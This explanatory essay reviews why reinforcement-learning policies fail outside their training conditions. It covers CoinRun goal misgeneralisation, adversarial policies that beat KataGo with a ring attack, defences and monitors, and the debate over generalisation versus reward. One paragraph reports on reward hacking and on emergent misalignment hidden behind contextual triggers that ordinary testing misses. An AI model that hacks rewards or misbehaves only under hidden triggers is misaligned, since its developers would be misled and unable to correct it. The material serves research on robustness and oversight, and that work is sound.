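The best-known example comes from the platform game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward in training, and running right is probably easier to learn.

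An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, a reader could mistake the 59% for evidence that the agent had partly learned to look for coins.

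That agent had trained on 100,000 levels, so a shortage of levels wasn't the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it, and larger shares helped more. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about 55% of the time, it would miss the coin in only about 0.9% of all the training levels. That small loss of reward was apparently enough to correct the policy.

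The 2% figure doesn't apply to every task. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a region around it, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An agent that heads for the corner is still rewarded when the cheese is nearby, whereas one that runs past a coin in the middle of a level can miss the reward.

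The agent's critic hadn't learned to value the coin either. Its predictions were much higher near the end of a level, but adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers also replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training, yet the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Developers who had used the critic to predict where the agent would go would have been wrong.

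Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell the two failures apart mathematically. It compares how well two kinds of explanation account for the agent's path, $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum covers agents that pursue some reward $R$, and the second covers fixed policies $d$ with no particular goal. The weights $\eta$ measure how plausible each candidate was beforehand. If the return is low but the first sum is larger than the second, the policy is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had memorised a sequence of moves and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation works in a grid world where every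 possible goal is a square, but it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that gets stuck, and the two failures call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. A more accurate model of the world should make incompetent failures rarer, but if the reward model is biased, better planning makes the agent more efficient at pursuing the wrong goal.

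No one knows how often this happens outside experiments. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, although the agent that followed its partner wasn't one of them.

In all these cases the reward was correct. If it is faulty, a policy can also learn to collect it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Researchers also worry that a language model that learns to reward hack on some tasks will misbehave on unrelated ones, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Anthropic examined this in a November 2025 study of its production training. One proposed remedy, inoculation prompting, is to instruct the model to misbehave during training, in the hope that it will behave better once the instruction is removed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual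 triggers. If so, a developer who tests the model only with ordinary prompts could wrongly conclude that the problem has gone.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

A policy can also perform badly when the rules haven't changed. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did and plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program just to beat it.

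The attacker could make only legal moves and had no access to KataGo's weights, though it could run KataGo's network on any position. Its training resembled self-play, except that it always played against frozen copies of KataGo, learned only from its own side of the game, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead. It began against early, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

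The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

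A new attacker, trained the same way against the patched KataGo, learned to exploit a different weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring.

| KataGo's look-ahead per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None, patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 steps, patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million steps, unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million steps, unpatched | 50 | 72% |

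With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take over an hour per move, even on a powerful home computer. The attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

These win rates don't measure KataGo's reliability in ordinary use. Players had used it for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. But the attacks prove that excellent average play doesn't limit how bad the worst case can be. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its games against the public, but it could still have a similar weakness, because people playing for four days search far less thoroughly than a program trained to find one.

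### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions that occur during the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images. Convolutional networks focus on local patterns, which might explain why they have trouble with a ring that stretches across the board.

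| Defence | Look-ahead per move | Won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

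The attacker with 91% used only 6% as much computation as its victim's training, and the one with 81% used less than 5%.

Each program trained against particular attacks learned to resist them. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the earlier attackers. But most of the effective new attacks again used rings, with small changes in the ring's size or in the stones inside it. People handle the variants about equally easily once someone has explained the idea. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise certain rings without learning the general principle.

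The transformer lost too, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it, but they didn't test this directly. The KataGo project moved its self-play to transformers in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. Tseng's experiment suggests that this change alone won't remove the weakness.

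The defences still made attacks harder to train. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games once KataGo looked 4,096 steps ahead. In the nine-round experiment, producing the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Finding attacks with less computation would therefore give the defender many more to learn from, and Tseng and colleagues think training against them might eventually work.

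Agents for other games have the same problem as those for Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents in simplified poker and other small games, with an adversary that removed some of their actions. Well-chosen removals hurt performance much more than random ones, and the agents didn't recover with further training. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-game agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them. The exact difference is uncertain because the comparison used one attack run per agent, but the agents' matches against each other clearly hadn't shown that some were easier to exploit.

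### What a perfect test score can promise

Suppose a policy passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

If a policy completes a number of trials without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly three divided by that number. Showing that it fails less than once in a million attempts would therefore take about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to be independent, so 1,000 attempts at the same ten mazes don't count as 1,000 trials.

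Above all, an upper limit on a policy's failure rate applies only to the distribution that the trials came from. The patched KataGo won all 1,000 games against the first attacker, which puts its rate of losing to that attacker below about 0.3%. That limit was correct for the first attacker, but the same patched system then lost all 1,048 games against the second.

The same problem can arise without an opponent. A hypothetical policy might rarely fail in familiar situations but fail half the time in unfamiliar ones, which make up 2% of its use.

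| Situations | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98% | 0.1% | 0.098% |
| Unfamiliar | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| All | 100% | | about 1.1% |

If the developers test only familiar situations, the policy has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. They would then report a failure rate below 0.3%, when the real rate is almost four times that figure. More practice on familiar situations would hardly help, since eliminating every failure there would only lower the overall failure rate to 1%.

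Sampling trials from real use would solve this, as long as real use stays the same. If unfamiliar situations rose from 2% to 5% of use, the failure rate would rise to about 2.6%, even though the policy hadn't changed.

### Sessions without resets

A policy's own actions can also create unfamiliar situations. Most training environments reset after each episode, which limits how much the effects of those actions can build up. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where it earns points for apples, loses points when monsters catch it and can pick up shields that destroy them. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present throughout. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields instead of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, because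 their training had included time after the monsters were gone.

In another of their experiments, the agent learned continuously and the environment never reset. It earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As soon as the agent became good at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave enough of them standing. When the researchers allowed regrowth to stop completely, the agent cut them all down and could never recover.

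Agents built on language models usually have fixed weights, but a long session fills their memory and changes the files they work on. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found that such agents can become less reliable from one session to the next as errors accumulate in their stored memory. The decline can be hard to notice because the agent's replies still look well formed. The paper attributes the problem to the whole harness, including how it compresses and revises memories, so testing the model alone would miss it.

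Starting afresh more often may not always help an agent. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) reset the agent's code environment once partway through long data-analysis tasks. This helped on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and hurt where it had been doing well, which makes sense because a reset removes both mistakes and useful work. But the researchers sorted the tasks by their scores without a reset, so chance alone would make the worst group look better and the best group look worse in a second run, and the true effect may be smaller than it seems.

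Keeping a memory can be useful too. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gave five agents a series of related research tasks, with and without a reset between tasks. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, agents scored 24 points higher on average when they kept their state. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points and only two of the five agents still did better without a reset, so in this test keeping state mostly made the work faster.

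*SWE-Shift* (2026) tested 17 coding systems on tasks where conditions changed partway through. All 17 scored 0% when a change to a tool, permission or session protocol stopped earlier commands from working, and also when they had to notice that evidence was out of date. When a hidden constraint came to light during the task, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 16.2% and GPT-6 Astra 14.9%, while 13 systems scored 0%. The uniform zeros may partly reflect strict scoring, so the systems may have made some progress, but the results show that strong models can't yet be trusted to finish a task correctly after such a change.

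### Can safeguards catch the failures?

If a policy can't handle every situation, it might be enough to recognise the ones it can't handle. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar situations in the earlier example and 5% of the familiar ones. If someone else handles every flagged situation successfully, the overall failure rate falls from 1.1% to about 0.2%. However, the detector would raise 67 alarms per 1,000 uses, only 18 of them for unfamiliar situations. If it caught only half the unfamiliar situations, the failure rate would be about 0.6%.

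The simplest detector is the policy's own confidence, which was useless in the Go attacks. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. Often the estimate fell only one move before the attacker captured the ring.

Shah and colleagues discuss training several models and handing over to a person when the models disagree. This can help only if the models fail differently. Langosco's agents consistently ran past the coin whatever the training seed, so a group of them would have agreed on the wrong action. Different Go programs also share the weakness to rings, which human players have used against several besides KataGo. Shah and colleagues add that requiring every model to agree may hand over too often, while weighting the models by plausibility depends on the assumptions behind the weights.

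A person who takes over from a policy needs enough time to act, and a warning one move before the capture would be little use to a KataGo user. A simpler controller reacts faster, but it has to cope with the situation in which the policy failed. In the drone-racing study, the conventional controller couldn't finish a lap under realistic conditions either. A robot arm can often stop, which isn't an option for a drone in flight.

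Fixed rules can override a policy at the right moment if someone knows in advance what to forbid. The rule against early passing stopped the first Go attack completely, and the patched KataGo still won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, so it lost little strength. But the rule did nothing against the ring attack, which the rule's designers hadn't anticipated.

Developers can also restrict where a policy may operate, as DeepMind did when it let AlphaStar play only on maps from its training. If the policy meets only the conditions that the tests sampled, the 0.3% limit applies to its actual use. But the restriction makes the policy less useful, and someone has to keep checking that the conditions still hold.

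A restriction on where a policy is used can cover only the features its designers thought of. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that keeps booking restaurants after its user has started to prefer video calls. Before 2020, few designers would have listed the absence of a pandemic as an operating condition. The ring attack on KataGo took place on an ordinary board under the ordinary rules of Go, so restricting KataGo to those conditions would not have prevented it.

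## Is generalisation the central obstacle?

The ring attack beat KataGo because its skill at ordinary Go didn't extend to an unusual kind of position. Similar failures occur in games, robots and language models, but a policy can also fail because its reward measures the wrong thing or because it had too little practice. Irpan (2018) already discussed several of these problems together in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. Researchers still disagree about which problem matters most, and so about what to work on.

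### Slower learners than people

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads the company SSI, called poor generalisation the most fundamental problem. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He was trying to explain why models that pass difficult tests still make elementary mistakes at work. A coding model may fix one bug but introduce a second, then bring back the first when it fixes the second.

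Sutskever compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that developers choose training tasks with the public tests in mind, which would raise test scores without improving much else if models generalise poorly.

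People may seem to learn quickly only because evolution has prepared them. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but starts with excellent vision. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement but doubts it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning than AI models, as well as useful prior knowledge. His argument isn't decisive, because a new programmer has had years of schooling and may be reusing abilities that evolved for language or planning.

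If he is right, better rewards and more practice will make models better at what they practise, but they will still be far worse than people at learning new things. The results from the simplified Atari games fit this prediction well, since agents with a correct reward and plenty of practice did worse on the easier versions, while people mostly did better.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to reconcile with Sutskever's claim, at least for small puzzle games, because Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on nearly every level. But the action counts exclude everything Astra learned beforehand, so his claim about how much experience models need could still be true even if a trained model adapts quickly.

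He does not measure the gap, and he declines to describe the learning principle he has in mind because, he says, companies no longer discuss all such ideas freely. He also has a stake in the diagnosis, since SSI has raised $3 billion and is betting on such research.

### Nobody can keep score

Outside games, someone has to decide what counts as success. If they choose badly, the policy will do the wrong thing even in situations it was trained in, and generalising better would only make it repeat the mistake in new ones.

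In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that the game-playing agents had little effect outside games because they never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill-defined. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

Developers of language models partly got around this by asking people to judge the models' answers. Silver and Sutton object that the judge rates a plan before anyone has tried it, so the agent can't discover a strategy that the judge underrates. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of following the plan. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from someone who ate the cake, rather than from an expert who only read the recipe.

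For a user who wants to get fitter, "Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests using a neural network to combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. Developers would adjust the network according to how satisfied the user is. This is a sketch of a solution, and it shifts part of the difficulty to the user, who has to notice if the measurements improve while their health doesn't.

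If the reward diagnosis is right, progress should depend on how well outcomes can be checked, even when the problems are new. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, supports this. It writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, which lets software check every step. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by practising with the checker. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that the system solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest one. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached the score of a silver medallist.

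AlphaProof hadn't seen those problems, so it did generalise. But it took days of computation and adapted itself to particular problems, so the exact checker helped it during the test as well as before. RIVER's gains from removing badly checked tasks also fit the reward diagnosis.

A good reward isn't enough, though. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had a correct reward throughout training, so scoring the same levels more accurately wouldn't have changed what they learned.

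### Too few successes to learn from

Even a perfect verifier teaches an agent little if the agent has to finish a long task before it gets a score. Sutskever describes how a language model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before a verifier grades its solution, and how it learns nothing until then. If the verifier only reports success or failure, the average information in its answer, in bits, is

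$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time, however long the attempt took.

Finding the first success is a problem in itself. Suppose a task consists of 20 decisions with two options each, and only one sequence of choices works. An agent that guesses has about a one in a million chance of succeeding on each attempt. If it found out after each decision whether it was right, and could undo wrong choices, it would make at most 20 mistakes. A good value function provides some of this feedback. In chess, a player who loses a piece knows something has gone wrong long before the game ends.

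Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks anything they make possible can also be done without them, only more slowly. This seems too dismissive, because for a task with a one in a million chance of success, "more slowly" may mean never in practice.

Yiding Jiang (not Minqi Jiang, who worked on prioritised level replay) builds on Silver and Sutton's argument in *The Era of Exploration* (2025). If agents have to generate their own data, the kind of experience they collect matters as well as the amount.

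Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, connect this directly to unseen levels. An agent that explores a training maze thoroughly learns about corridors that its best route never uses. Knowing those corridors doesn't raise its training score, but a test maze may start the agent in one of them. Among methods that learn values, as DQN does, their exploration method was the first to achieve strong results on both Procgen and Crafter, a survival game with randomly generated worlds.

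Two results favour the argument about exploration over the simpler argument about quantity. The Freeway agent got worse in heavier traffic while it kept practising the original game, whereas more practice of any kind should help if a lack of data were the whole problem. The CoinRun agent with unlimited levels did better on new levels because its extra practice took place on different levels.

### Every algorithm is a promise about other problems

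Another possibility is that researchers have already found better methods but can't tell which ones they are. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) starts from the fact that the field still relies on variants of PPO after about a decade of new algorithms.

He argues that nobody cares about Atari scores for their own sake, so a paper that reports an improvement on Atari implies that its method will also improve results on some other problem. The paper rarely tests this claim, and often can't, because each reader has a different problem in mind. Computer vision researchers were luckier because they could use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that resembled many of the tasks people wanted to solve. Readers of a reinforcement learning paper, he says, tend to remember the idea and ignore the results, then go back to PPO because it has already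 worked in games, robotics and language models.

Vinitsky acknowledges that some newer methods, including GRPO, have caught on. He thinks they did because each came with a conspicuous success, which not every useful improvement can be expected to have.

His complaint concerns whether an *algorithm* works in other environments when someone trains a new policy there. An algorithm could pass that test everywhere and still produce policies that fail on levels they weren't trained on. So solving his problem would not necessarily solve Sutskever's, though it would make a solution easier to recognise.

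There is good evidence that the ranking of methods changes from one environment to another. Prioritised level replay clearly beat random selection on Procgen but did no better in preliminary runs on Kinetix. *Towards Deployable RL* (2023) had already criticised how much the best methods for Atari differed from the best ones for MuJoCo, a simulator for control tasks.

Noise makes comparisons harder still. Suppose two algorithms differ by 5 points on average, and the results of each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20. With 50 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

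$$20\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50} + \tfrac{1}{50}} = 4$$

so a real advantage of 5 points would often be statistically indistinguishable from none.

Language models have a related problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2026) found that they perform almost as well on the test sets of current benchmarks as on the training sets, but stress tests showed that they rely on brittle shortcuts. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would think generalisation was no longer an obstacle.

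Vinitsky proposes testing algorithms on a very large number of environments, using fast implementations such as PufferLib to keep the running time down. If he is right, this should show that some published methods are reliably better than PPO. He admits that the environments would still be stand-ins for the problems people care about, and that fast simulators favour algorithms that spend most of their running time collecting experience.

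### A world too big to finish learning

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed object to the idea that an agent's training should ever end. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarises Javed's "big world hypothesis" as the claim that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent therefore can't represent the best policy or value function exactly and has to approximate them.

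An agent with limited memory can do better by updating an approximation than by looking for the best fixed one. Suppose it can store only one number, which it uses to predict a signal that alternates between 100 steps at 0 and 100 steps at 1. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. An agent that always predicts the last value it saw is wrong once every 100 steps, so its average squared error is 0.01.

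*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the idea a formal basis. It treats the agent as a small part of the computation that makes up its environment, so the environment has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent becomes. In this setting, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. But the agent's objective is to keep producing behaviour that is complex yet predictable from its past experience, which rewards continued learning, so the result doesn't imply that a welding robot has to keep learning to weld.

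Continual learning has two separate problems. The first is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old skills. Take a network with two weights and the output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right output is 1. Training from zero gives both weights the value 0.5. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right output is 0, so further training lowers $w_1$ to 0 and doesn't change $w_2$. The output for task A falls to 0.5, although weights of 0 and 1 would have solved both tasks. Mixing examples of A into the training for B would have produced those weights.

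The second problem is loss of plasticity, where the network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated it by training networks on a long series of tasks made from ImageNet. In each task, the network had to tell apart a new pair of object types, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. Although the tasks didn't get harder, by the 2,000th the networks did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

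The researchers, who include Sutton, then trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. It failed even when the friction never changed. Its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to any input.

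Their remedy is continual backpropagation, which is ordinary training except that each step also resets a tiny proportion of little-used units to random starting values. This gives the network fresh units to learn with and disturbs little of what it has already learned. On the ImageNet tasks, it kept the network able to learn, apparently indefinitely. A penalty on large weights also helped a lot. The robot experiments combined the two methods because continual backpropagation alone was very sensitive to its settings.

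In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The ImageNet and robot experiments measured how well a network learned new tasks, not how well it remembered old ones, so they don't establish that. Forgetting may also be less severe in pretrained models. For example, a model that Xi and colleagues trained in WebShop kept almost all of its skill there after further training in TextCraft.

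The distinctive prediction of the big world hypothesis is that a frozen policy will fall behind however broadly its developers trained it. In *SWE-Shift*, some coding systems scored zero after their tools changed, which is consistent with this. Astra succeeded at unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games with fixed weights, learning each game by keeping notes, which counts against the stronger view that the weights have to change. But these games are short, and notes may not be enough for months of work.

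Continual learning also doesn't prevent the first failure. Even the successful versions of the walking robot performed worse each time the friction changed, and recovered only with practice. That drop is less acceptable for a robot walking down a staircase than for one in a simulator.

### Would enough experience be enough?

Silver and Sutton are more optimistic about existing methods than Sutskever is. They argue that human data is running out as a source of improvement, and that agents should learn mainly from "streams" of experience that last for months or years. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep and activity over that time instead of starting afresh with each question. It would also learn a world model, plan with it and correct its errors as new measurements came in.

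They believe that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a powerful enough foundation. Sutskever doubts that a hundred times as much scale would transform what models can do. Their argument, unlike his, implies that agents' abilities will keep broadening as they gain more experience of their own. AlphaProof's 100 million proofs are the best evidence for this, but they come from a field where practice is easy to generate and checking is exact. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that more practice can also narrow the range of problems a language model can solve, at least in fairly small models and training runs.

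Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world experience takes time to gather, which limits how fast agents can learn from it. For example, nobody can complete the trials of a new drug overnight. They present this delay as a possible safety benefit, since it would slow down AI systems that improve themselves. The delay also means that agents can't make up for poor generalisation with more attempts in fields where each attempt is slow.

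Sutton seems less satisfied with existing methods than the 2025 paper suggests. He and Javed have since founded Oak Lab in Toronto, and The Indian Express reports that they want to rethink deep learning entirely. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, without storing or replaying data. Learning without old data rules out the simplest protection against forgetting, which is to mix old examples in with new ones.

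### What to spend on next

These diagnoses overlap because an improvement in one area can make up for a weakness in another. An agent that generalises better needs less data, and one that learns quickly in a new situation needs less training in advance. Ghosh and colleagues showed that generalisation and fast learning are hard to separate because an agent that is uncertain about a new level does best by testing its guesses there.

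Suppose one kitchen robot needs 100,000 practice attempts before delivery and none afterwards, while another needs no preparation but 20 attempts in every new kitchen. For 1,000 kitchens, the second robot needs 20,000 attempts in total, far fewer than the first. For 10,000 kitchens it needs 200,000, twice as many as the first. It also practises in customers' kitchens, where its mistakes can break their plates. Which robot is better depends on the number of kitchens and how much damage a mistake does, as well as on the learning method.

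Sutskever imagines a future system as a very capable 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it. Sutton and Javed want something similar. Their views differ more clearly on how a laboratory should divide its budget.

| Diagnosis | What to fund next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | New learning methods, tested in modest experiments | Adding environments steadily improves results in very different ones |
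| Reward | Better verifiers and measurements of real outcomes | Agents with accurate rewards keep failing in new situations |
| Data and exploration | Value functions, exploration methods and faster simulators | Much more varied practice brings little improvement |
| Evaluation | Tests of existing algorithms in many environments | A broad comparison finds nothing reliably better than PPO |
| Continual learning | Agents that keep learning after release | Frozen models with good notes keep up with change for months |
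| Scale of experience | Long-running agents that learn from real outcomes | Improvement stops at familiar tasks as experience grows |

Sutskever says AI companies already have teams whose only job is to build new training environments. Patel asks whether they should keep adding environments or look for a method that lets a model learn in one environment and improve in others. The results so far support different answers for different kinds of task. Yao and colleagues' terminal agents gained almost nothing from training in more than four domains. Xi and colleagues trained agents in environments that had less in common with each other, and those agents improved mainly in the environments they had trained in.

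A laboratory could test this on its own models by keeping several very different environments out of training and checking the models' scores on them after each new batch of training environments is added. If those scores keep rising, more environments are probably worth the money. If scores rise only in the training environments, the laboratory has good reason to spend more on learning methods.
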